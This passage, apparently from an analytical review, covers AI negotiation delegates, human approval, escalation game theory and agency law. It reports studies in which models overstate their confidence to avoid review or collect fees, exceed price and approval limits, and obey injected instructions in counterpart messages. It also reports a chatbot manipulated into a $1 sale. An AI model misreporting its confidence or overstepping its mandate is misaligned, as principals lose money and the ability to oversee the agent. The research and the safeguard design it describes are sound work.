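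A counterpart could exploit this. In another of Turan's simulations, an attacker hid one harmful action among harmless ones. With 50 harmless actions and a policy that referred most of them for review, the tired reviewer approved the harmful one 40% of the time. A supplier could similarly propose 50 trivial contract changes along with one that removes the warranty.

Fewer approval requests do not guarantee better decisions. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved every action separately. Others first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something. The rules reduced requests from 18 to about 11, but the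 rate at which participants blocked unwanted behaviour was 20 percentage points lower in this group.

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. They personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through. Yan compared whole designs, so the experiment cannot show why people who received fewer requests approved more of the unwanted ones. Setting the rules may have made them trust the requests that still reached them. A principal who answers "ask me" to every question about the mandate does little to reduce the work of supervision.

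### Approving a plan in advance

A principal can instead approve the delegate's plan before the talks. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes Plan Mode, a Claude Code feature in which the agent shows the user everything it intends to do. The user can edit the plan, approve it as a whole, and still interrupt later. For a bicycle sale, the plan might be to open at 95, offer free delivery before cutting the price, and ask before going below 75.

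Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may pay more attention to plans, but a plan may also contain more to object to than a single command.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people who used AI agents for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making card payments. Users who took part in planning and execution could fix flawed plans and correct errors. But plausible plans led people to trust agents that were wrong, and in some tasks users' changes made the plan worse.

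A negotiation plan also depends on what the counterpart does. The seller may approve a good plan for a buyer who haggles over price and then meet one who offers a different bicycle in exchange. Plan approval therefore works best with a few later checks. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) calculated when an agent should pause during a long task to minimize the time users spend finding and repairing errors. Participants finished in 13.5% less time with these intermediate checks than with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred them.

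The saving came from catching errors before later steps built on them. In bargaining, the delegate often cannot redo earlier steps, because the counterpart will remember an offer of 75. So a check just before the first offer is likely to be more useful than one just before the last.

### Delegates that misstate their confidence

Unlike a price threshold, a low-confidence trigger depends on how the delegate judges its own ability, so it fails if the delegate overstates its confidence. If the delegate is 96% sure but reports 99%, it closes a deal with an expected loss of $80 to avoid a review that costs $40.

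Some of these errors may be strategic. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, October 2026) models an agent that earns a fee whenever a user delegates a task to it, whether or not it succeeds. The agent knows whether it is likely to succeed and reports high or low confidence. The user then delegates the task or does it herself, and learns how good the agent is only if she delegates.

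Honest reporting is not an equilibrium in this game. If the user believes that the agent is honest, she attributes a failure after a high-confidence report to bad luck. The agent can therefore claim high confidence on a hard task, collect the fee and keep its reputation. It has a reason not to exaggerate its confidence only if she suspects it of exaggerating.

Arghal and colleagues then gave the agent's role to a language model and told the model its true chance of success on each task. It reported high confidence on 98% of the tasks it would probably complete and on 56% of those it would probably fail. If half of all tasks are ones it would probably fail, those tasks account for about 36% of its high-confidence reports.

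They estimate that this behaviour eliminated 68% of what a user who believed the reports could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. Even a user who knew exactly how often the agent bluffed would still suffer 71% of that loss, because she could not tell which reports were bluffs. On real mathematics questions, where the model had to judge its own chances, the same incentives raised its overconfidence from about 10 to 19 percentage points.

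An AI delegate for a bicycle seller earns no fee, but training could give it a similar incentive by rewarding deals completed without interruption. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, analysed an agent that is rewarded both for accurate confidence reports and for acting without approval. Under a common scoring rule, reporting *r* when the true probability is *p* costs the agent (*r* − *p*)². Suppose that acting alone brings a reward of *w*, and that the agent may do so only if it reports at least 98%. An agent below that threshold then gains by reporting 98% if

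*w* > (0.98 − *p*)².

Even a reward of 0.01 is enough to make an agent skip review for every *p* above 88%. With $2,000 at stake, an agent that is really 88% sure would close a deal with an expected loss of $240 instead of asking for a $40 review.

Among other remedies, Lovén and colleagues propose separating the roles, so that the agent that benefits from acting alone doesn't decide whether it may. A second model could estimate the chance of a mistake, or the principal could rely on triggers that ordinary software can check, such as price. Reviewing a random sample of confident decisions also helps measure the problem, but slowly, because the number of cases needed grows with the inverse square of the amount by which the agent overstates its confidence. Detecting an overstatement of one percentage point takes about 100 times as many cases as detecting one of ten.

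### How escalation changes the bargaining

Escalation also affects what each side demands. In the earlier game of wide and narrow mandates, a floor of 90 and a ceiling of 70 led to deadlock. Suppose the delegates instead refer such a clash to their principals, who agree on the even split of 80 after each side has lost *k* in time and effort.

| Seller's gain, buyer's gain | Buyer's mandate is wide | Buyer's ceiling is 70 |
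|---|---|---|
| **Seller's mandate is wide** | 20, 20 | 10, 30 |
| **Seller's floor is 90** | 30, 10 | 20 − *k*, 20 − *k* |

If the buyer's mandate is wide, the seller does better with a narrow one, by 30 to 20. If the buyer's mandate is narrow, a narrow mandate gives the seller 20 − *k* and a wide one gives 10. The narrow mandate is therefore better in both cases if

20 − *k* > 10, so *k* < 10.

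The buyer's position is the same. Both choose narrow mandates, and each ends with 20 − *k*. If *k* is 4, each gets 16, although both would have had 20 with wide mandates. When each side loses little by escalating, escalation prevents deadlock, but it also removes the danger that might have kept both sides moderate.

If *k* is above 10, each side again wants to be narrow only when the other is wide. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, let *q* be the chance that the other side is narrow. The two choices are equally good when

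20 − 10*q* = 30 − (10 + *k*)*q*, so *q* = 10/*k*.

Each side then expects 20 − 100/*k*. At *k* = 12.5, each side is narrow 80% of the time, 64% of negotiations end in a costly referral, and each side expects 12. At *k* = 20, a referral uses up the whole gain, as deadlock did, and each side expects 15. Both sides do worst when the cost is near 10, where each expects only about 10. That cost is low enough that both sides keep risking a referral, but high enough to do serious damage.

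All this assumes that a wide-mandate buyer who meets a floor of 90 has to pay it or leave. In practice, the buyer can often ask the seller's delegate to consult the owner. If that also leads to a price of 80, at a cost of *k* to each side, the buyer gains 10 by accepting 90 and 20 − *k* by refusing. If *k* is below 10, the buyer refuses, and the seller gains 20 − *k* instead of 30. The narrow mandate leaves the seller *k* worse off than a wide one, which would have let both sides settle at 80 without a referral. A wide mandate is then never worse for the seller than a narrow one, and it is better when the buyer's mandate is also wide.

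If *k* is above 10, the buyer prefers to pay 90. This restores the leverage, and also the risk that both sides adopt narrow limits and reach an expensive impasse.

The figure of 10 is the distance between the limit and the even split. A floor of 80 + *a* leaves the buyer 20 − *a*, so the buyer pays it rather than force a referral only if *a* is no more than *k*. If the principal can answer quickly and cheaply, the floor gives little leverage, as is the case with a floor that the seller can lower while the buyer waits.

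A referral may cost one side more than the other. Suppose it costs the seller 1 and the buyer, who needs a bicycle today, 12. The buyer would get 8 from a referral and so pays 90. The seller would get 19 from a referral but only 10 from accepting the buyer's ceiling of 70, and so has no reason to accept 70.

### What a referral reveals

Under the seller's price rule, the delegate refuses offers below 60 and asks the seller about those from 60 to 75. An AI delegate usually replies in seconds. If it refuses 58 at once but takes 20 minutes to answer 62, the buyer can guess that a person considered the second offer and that the seller's reservation value, the most valuable fact in the negotiation, lies between the two. The buyer can guess this even if the seller refuses 62.

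People similarly reveal their limits by how long they take to respond. Konovalov and Krajbich (2023), in *Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings*, ran bargaining experiments in which a seller made an offer and, if the buyer refused, a second one. Buyers refused bad offers quickly and good ones slowly. When sellers could see the response times, they cut the price less after a slow refusal. Buyers who knew sellers were watching refused faster, but their timing still reflected how good the offer was.

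Not everyone notices a pause. Konovalov and Krajbich found little sign that participants used timing when they could observe it from the start but nothing drew their attention to it. A pause may be harder to hide from an AI counterpart, which can easily record the time of every message.

Pauses can also drive buyers away. *Deliberation during online bargaining reveals strategic information*, a study of eBay, found that buyers and sellers took hours longer to reject good offers than bad ones. Buyers were less likely to make another offer to a slow seller, even though they could have read the delay as a sign that the seller was tempted.

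A seller can hide referrals by replying at fixed times, such as noon and six o'clock, whether or not the delegate had to ask. In the University of Birmingham's *Taking time to seal a deal reveals insights into online buyers*, Krajbich gives a similar example of an employer who announces the date of a hiring decision in advance so that the timing does not reveal interest in a candidate. However, fixed reply times delay even easy decisions.

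Random pauses cause less delay but hide less. Suppose the buyer thinks an offer is equally likely to be one that the delegate must refer or one that it may refuse alone. The delegate pauses over every offer of the first kind and over a share *f* of the second. After a pause, the chance that the seller is considering the offer is

1/(1 + *f*).

If the delegate never pauses at random, the buyer can be certain that a pause means a referral to the principal. If the delegate also pauses over a quarter of the offers it could refuse alone, the buyer is still 80% sure. The figure returns to 50% only if the delegate pauses every time, which amounts to a fixed delay. The delegate can pause without lying, as long as it doesn't falsely claim to be consulting someone. It can also make a referral less obvious by discussing delivery or payment while it waits for an answer about price.

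### Counterparts that wait for the principal

A rule that sends the delegate back to its principal at an impasse gives the counterpart a reason to create one. Suppose a seller's delegate can't accept less than 84 and must consult the seller after three rounds without movement, and the seller then usually agrees to 80. A buyer who has learned this offers 80 three times in a row. If the delay costs the buyer less than the 4 saved on the price, the buyer comes out ahead and will do the same next time.

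Labour negotiators face a similar problem when an arbitrator settles their disputes. If the arbitrator tends to choose the midpoint between the two final positions, a concession of 10 moves the award 5 against the side that made it, so both sides have reason not to concede. IZA World of Labor's *Alternative dispute resolution*, a review of research on dispute resolution procedures, warns that they may be "addictive", meaning that the parties rely on them more over time. A principal who settles a referred case by splitting the difference invites the same behaviour.

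Fixed referral times also help here, because they make stalling take longer. If the seller considers impasses only on Fridays, and waiting until then costs the buyer 5, the buyer is better off paying 84 now. But a buyer who can pay only 82 must also wait until Friday, and may buy another bicycle in the meantime.

Random referral makes stalling risky instead of slow. Suppose an impasse goes to the seller with probability *r* and otherwise ends the talks. A buyer who would pay 100 gains 16 by accepting 84. Stalling brings 20*r* on average if waiting costs nothing, so the buyer accepts when

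20*r* < 16, so *r* < 80%.

With a floor of 90, *r* would have to be below 50%. The drawback of this method is that some talks end without a deal even though the seller would gladly have sold at 82. The seller also has to resist reopening those talks, because a buyer who expects a second chance risks nothing by stalling.

A regular seller may do better to change how it resolves impasses than how often its agent refers them to a person. If the seller considers whether each referred buyer can pay more, and refuses those who probably can, buyers can no longer rely on stalling to get 80. This takes more of the seller's attention than automatic approval, but it preserves sales to buyers who have reached their limit.

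## Deals made outside the mandate

A limit constrains the bargaining only if the delegate keeps to it or if deals that break it are not binding. Suppose a seller would accept 60 for a bicycle, gives an AI delegate a secret floor of 80, and later learns that it has agreed to sell for 70. The software around the delegate could have blocked the agreement, but now that it has been made, the law determines whether the seller has to hand over the bicycle.

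### Actual and apparent authority

Courts have long dealt with human agents who exceed their instructions. American courts often follow the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the common law. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines two kinds of authority.

An agent has actual authority to take a step if the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it taken. An agent told by a seller to refuse any offer below 80 has no actual authority to sell at 70. If the seller had only said "try for 80," the agent might have that authority, because 80 would be a target rather than a hard limit.

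Apparent authority exists when a third party reasonably believes that the agent has authority and can trace that belief to something the principal said or did. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) distinguishes this from actual authority, which rests on the agent's own reasonable belief. A seller who advertises a bicycle and sends buyers to an AI to agree on a price has given them grounds to believe that the AI can close a sale. The AI's own assurance that it may accept 70 would not be enough, because it does not come from the seller.

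Apparent authority can bind a seller to a deal the seller had forbidden. It can also outlast a change of instructions. If the seller raises the minimum price from 60 to 80 during the talks, the delegate loses its actual authority to accept 70, but a buyer who hasn't heard of the change can still reasonably rely on the delegate's apparent authority to do so. A principal who tightens a mandate during negotiations should therefore tell the counterpart as well as the delegate. Under the Restatement, a principal whose existence the buyer does not know about also cannot rely on instructions that give the agent less authority than the buyer would reasonably expect.

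However, the buyer's belief that the agent had authority has to be reasonable. McDermott's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) compares two early chatbot cases. Air Canada's customers could plausibly think its chatbot spoke for the airline. In the other case, a customer manipulated a car dealer's chatbot into selling a Chevrolet Tahoe for $1, and nobody could reasonably think the dealer had authorised that. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies the same test to a shop chatbot that granted an 80% discount.

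This test protects a principal from absurd deals much better than from deals slightly outside the mandate. A buyer has reason to doubt that an agent is authorized to sell a bicycle for 1, but not for 70. Limits that principals set to get a better price are usually close to what a reasonable buyer would expect to pay, so apparent authority is most likely to override those limits.

These rules apply to AI only by analogy, because a computer program cannot legally be an agent, as Kleinberger (2011) explains in a textbook on agency law. A principal can seek compensation from a human agent who breaches the duty to stay within actual authority. A program has no money and owes no legal duties, so the seller bears the loss unless the company that supplied the program has agreed to cover it.

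### Adopting an unauthorised deal

Lawyers use "ratification" in a different sense from Putnam's. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* quotes the definition as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another," which gives the act the effect it would have had with actual authority. Legal ratification makes a deal binding after an agent has made it without authority, whereas both sides in a two-level game know from the start that the deal needs approval.

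If the delegate had neither actual nor apparent authority to sell at 70, the seller can still adopt the sale. The seller generally has to know the important facts first, so an adoption based on a delegate's false report may not hold. *Authorization By Ratification*, an old textbook chapter, adds two conditions. The principal must adopt the whole deal, so the seller could not keep the price of 70 and drop the free delivery that went with it. The other party may withdraw until the principal adopts it.

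### The sale at 70 under three rules

Assume that the buyer would pay up to 100, and would have paid 80 if the delegate had kept to its floor. The seller would then have gained 20. The result of the sale at 70 depends on the rule that applies:

| Rule | What happens to the sale | Who bears the risk of the breach | Force of the secret floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deal binds. | The seller must sell at 70 and gains 10. | The seller | Only as strong as the delegate's obedience |
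| The deal does not bind unless the seller adopts it. | The seller can adopt it or refuse. | The buyer, who had no warning | Strong only if the seller would refuse 70 |
| The buyer knew that the seller had to approve. | The 70 is a proposal, which the seller can approve or refuse. | The buyer, who can prepare for a refusal | Strong only if the buyer expects a refusal |

If the deal binds, the buyer has a reason to press the delegate to sell below its floor. Let *b* be the chance that the delegate accepts 70, and suppose the buyer can buy at 80 if it refuses. The expected price is then 80 − 10*b*, so pressing is worthwhile whenever it costs the buyer less than 10*b*.

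If the law does not bind the seller to the deal, the seller is safe from losing 5 on a sale at 55. But the seller would rather sell at 70 than not sell, and so may well adopt a deal at that price. A buyer who expects this still has reason to press for 70, because the law cannot make the seller refuse a profitable sale.

A rule that releases sellers from such deals also has a cost for sellers who never use it. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 10% chance that a sale at 70 will fall through, and would then lose 10 because another seller has gone. The deal is worth

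0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 10 = 26

to the buyer, instead of 30. To be as well off as with a certain deal at 70, the buyer would need a price of about 65.6. Because secret floors are invisible, buyers would have to make this allowance with every seller.

Warning the buyer that the seller must approve any deal removes the delegate's apparent authority without revealing the floor. The buyer can keep other sellers waiting until the seller answers. The seller could also disclose the floor. A buyer who knows that the delegate may not go below 80 can't reasonably believe that it may accept 70. Disclosure gives the floor legal force and may also influence the buyer's offer, although the seller can still accept less.

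### Current law on contracts made by software

The main American statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model text that nearly every state has adopted. Under its central rule, which appears in West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction*, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or agreed. A seller therefore cannot escape the sale at 70 merely because no person saw it. The act leaves the contract's terms to other law and has no special rule for a program that exceeds a secret limit.

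UNCITRAL, the United Nations trade law body, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, which has no force until a country enacts it. Under the published text (UNCITRAL, 2025), an automated system's action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure for attributing it. An unexpected result is not enough by itself to change that attribution.

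An optional article softens this. The other party cannot rely on an action if two conditions hold:

- the user could not reasonably have expected the action
- the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

The secret floor of 80 would probably fail the second condition, since nothing about a price of 70 would alert the buyer. It might also fail the first, because once sellers know that AI delegates sometimes ignore their limits, they will find it harder to argue that nobody could have expected a breach.

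In a Chinese case reported by Sixth Tone, a user named Liang asked a chatbot about a university, and it invented a campus. When Liang produced evidence, the chatbot said it would pay compensation if it was wrong and suggested a lawsuit. The Hangzhou Internet Court rejected the claim in January 2026, holding that the AI could not make a binding declaration of its own and that the developer had not authorised it to make one for the company. According to Gowling WLG, neither side appealed, so the judgment is final.

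*Artificial acceptance*, an analysis by the British law firm Cripps, also starts from the premise that an AI has no legal identity, but it reaches the opposite result for AI shoppers. It treats the AI as an instrument, so the user is bound by the terms the AI accepts. The two positions can be reconciled because Liang's chatbot supplied information and its developer had never offered it as a way to make contracts, whereas the bicycle seller deployed an agent to make one. The Hangzhou ruling therefore gives the seller little help.

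Two other American developments are less directly relevant. *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (PYMNTS, 2026) explains that under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants cannot shift the blame for harm onto an AI that they built, altered or deployed. The law does not settle whether a contract exists. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, whose agent shopped through customers' Amazon accounts. Ballard Spahr (2026) concludes that computer-access claims are now harder to bring when an agent works through the customer's own account and device. The court left retailers free to enforce their terms of service, which could limit what AI agents may do.

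A business may honour a mistaken deal whether or not the law requires it to. Tarantas News' *A BMW dealer let an AI run negotiations*, a second-hand account of a CBC News story, describes a Toronto dealer whose AI offered a customer too much to buy back a car, apparently because it had confused the price with the balance of a loan. The dealer honoured the offer after the story came out and replaced the AI's mandate with an approval requirement, saying that only people would give final figures in future.

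### Agreeing in advance who bears the risk

Companies don't have to wait for legislation. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains clauses that two businesses, or the users of a marketplace, could adopt before their systems start dealing. The text is a May 2026 working draft that the European Law Institute has not yet approved.

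One of its definitions treats any departure from the parameters a user has set as an "unexpected outcome." The parties can choose the consequence. Under one option, the user is not bound, and under another, the user is bound unless it promptly objects. A third option also lets the user accept the deal despite the departure.

That third option protects the user but can be unfair to the counterpart. Suppose there is a 30% chance that somebody else offers the seller 90 before the time for objecting runs out. A seller who may keep or cancel the sale at 70 can expect

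0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 10 = 16,

compared with 10 from a binding sale. The first buyer loses the bicycle whenever a better offer arrives. A dishonest seller could even record a floor of 95 and run a delegate that ignores it, so that every sale below 95 could be cancelled. The draft has a partial remedy, a clause under which each party's settings must match the parameters stated in the contract. The parties would also need a record of those settings that neither could alter, for which signed mandates would be useful.

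### How often AI delegates break their limits

SovereignNegotiation-Bench, the benchmark Liu used to compare 17 open models, distinguishes absolute limits from requirements to ask the person being represented. In one scenario, a delegate negotiates a $5,450 hospital bill for a patient named Ethan. It may agree to pay up to $2,650 on its own, must ask Ethan about any amount between $2,650 and $3,600, and must never agree to more than $3,600. In one scenario out of ten, no acceptable deal exists and the delegate should walk away.

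Each model went through 1,435 test scenarios. Liu found that models agreed to terms beyond the principal's absolute limit in 1% to 26% of negotiations, with a median of 3%. They skipped a required approval in 2% to 23%, with a median of 12%. The approval figures include sharing a protected document without permission, so not all of these breaches were deals. Still, these models seem to have more trouble following a rule to ask first than a price limit.

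Instructions hidden in the counterpart's messages raised the overall breach rate by 16 percentage points, while false claims that a law or company policy capped the payment did not raise it. Depending on the model, delegates obeyed a hidden instruction in 5% to 57% of the negotiations that contained one, by revealing an identity detail or accepting a deal that needed approval. A buyer who obtained a sale this way would have a weak claim to apparent authority, because the buyer would know that the acceptance did not come from the seller's instructions. But the seller would still have to discover and prove the trick.

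*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) shows where price limits used to fail. In the study, nine models, including GPT-3.5, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, bought and sold electronics, vehicles and property. Newer models have since replaced all nine, so the results are not a guide to current systems. Every model faced every other in both roles, across 50 products and for up to 30 rounds. The buyer's instructions stated a budget, and the seller's stated the wholesale cost. Both told the agent to reject a deal that broke its limit.

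Buyer agents exceeded their budgets at rates from 0.36% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.76% for Qwen2.5-7B. Seller agents sold below cost at rates from 0.31% for o4-mini to 7.91% for Qwen2.5-7B. In an example from Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), an agent agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone on behalf of a buyer who hoped to spend $500.

The breach rate depended heavily on the buyer's budget, which the experiment set at five levels from 120% of the retail price down to 80% of the wholesale cost. No buyer exceeded a budget at or above the retail price, where there was little reason to do so. At the lowest level, no price could satisfy both sides, so the right result was no deal. Sellers broke their limits most often there, in almost 18.5% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B. The agents were reluctant to walk away, and a narrow mandate requires them to do so more often.

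The same study offers some support for narrow limits. Buyers with the lowest budgets won discounts nearly 9 percentage points larger than buyers with the highest. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of effort by agents with generous budgets, which tended to accept the first price they could afford. Some of the gap probably arises because a buyer with a low budget can only close at a low price. Some agents with large budgets also revealed them, and then paid more than the list price when the seller raised its demand to match.

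### Limits in the prompt and limits in software

A limit in the delegate's instructions works only if the delegate follows it. *Agent Contracts* (2026), a design for controlling what agents spend on computing, calls this soft enforcement and describes it as best-effort. In its hard enforcement, a separate monitor counts what the agent uses and stops it at the limit, whatever the agent does.

Liu tested both protective instructions and a software guard on Qwen3.5-9B. The table compares the two approaches by the share of negotiations with each result.

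| Protection | Deal beyond the absolute limit | Required approval skipped | Private information revealed | Deal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 4% | 12% | 54% | 59% |
| Added checklist of duties | 3% | 8% | 49% | 55% |
| PrincipalBench instructions | 3% | 3% | 35% | 26% |
| Software guard | 0% | 2% | 57% | 54% |

The guard stopped every deal beyond the absolute limit and prevented few agreements overall, but only the written instructions reduced disclosure. A principal can sensibly use both, with software for anything that can be checked as a number or a yes-or-no condition and instructions for what the delegate says. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from one small model, but a guard should also stop every deal beyond the limit with other models, since that result follows from how a guard works.

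Even low breach rates matter if the counterpart can try again. Suppose the delegate gives way to a demand for 70 in a share *b* of conversations, and a buyer's AI opens *n* separate conversations under different names. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *b*)ⁿ.

If an agent breaches its price floor in 2% of attempts, a buyer who tries 20 times has a 33% chance of getting a price below the floor. At a breach rate of 12%, the chance is 92%. If such deals bind, and a breach means a sale at 70 instead of the floor of 80, the seller gets about 76.7 on average in the first case and 70.8 in the second. A guard that blocks every sale below 80 keeps the price at 80 however often the buyer tries.

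Such a guard has to act before the delegate commits the principal. The monitor in *Agent Contracts* checks consumption after each action, because the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) is known only when a response is complete. That is good enough for a computing budget, where one extra response uses little computing, but a check after the delegate has accepted 70 comes too late.

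The guard also has to cover every way the agent can accept an offer. If it blocks the "accept" button but lets through a message that reads "Agreed, 70 it is," a court could find that the message formed a contract. The seller can filter the agent's messages, or tell buyers at the outset that only a confirmation from the seller's system makes a sale. Telling buyers this also removes the basis for apparent authority, and UNCITRAL's model law allows the parties to agree on such a procedure.

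Requesting approval should likewise be separate from granting it. In *Concordat* (2026), a programming tool for AI agents, the model can request approval, but only a function supplied by the application can grant it, so the model cannot approve its own deal by misreading a message from its principal. When one agent passes work to another, the tool also deducts the second agent's allowance from the first's, so the two cannot spend the same money twice.

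Enforced limits can fail through ordinary programming errors. An early version of *Concordat* accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its allowance by giving another agent a negative one. It also let agents continue after their dollar budget ran out. The developers fixed both errors in the next version. A company that relies on a guard should test it with deals it ought to refuse, including unusual ones.

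The strictest software limit lets an agent offer only fixed options, so it cannot agree to anything outside its mandate. Walmart's 2022 supplier chatbot, for example, could offer 30, 60 or 90 days' notice before termination in return for better payment terms. *Game Over* (Eidenmüller 2024) compares negotiating with it to choosing from a menu. Suppliers could not talk the chatbot into anything else, so the limit was believable without proof. But a supplier with a better idea for both sides had no way to propose it, and only a buyer as large as Walmart can expect suppliers to accept this.
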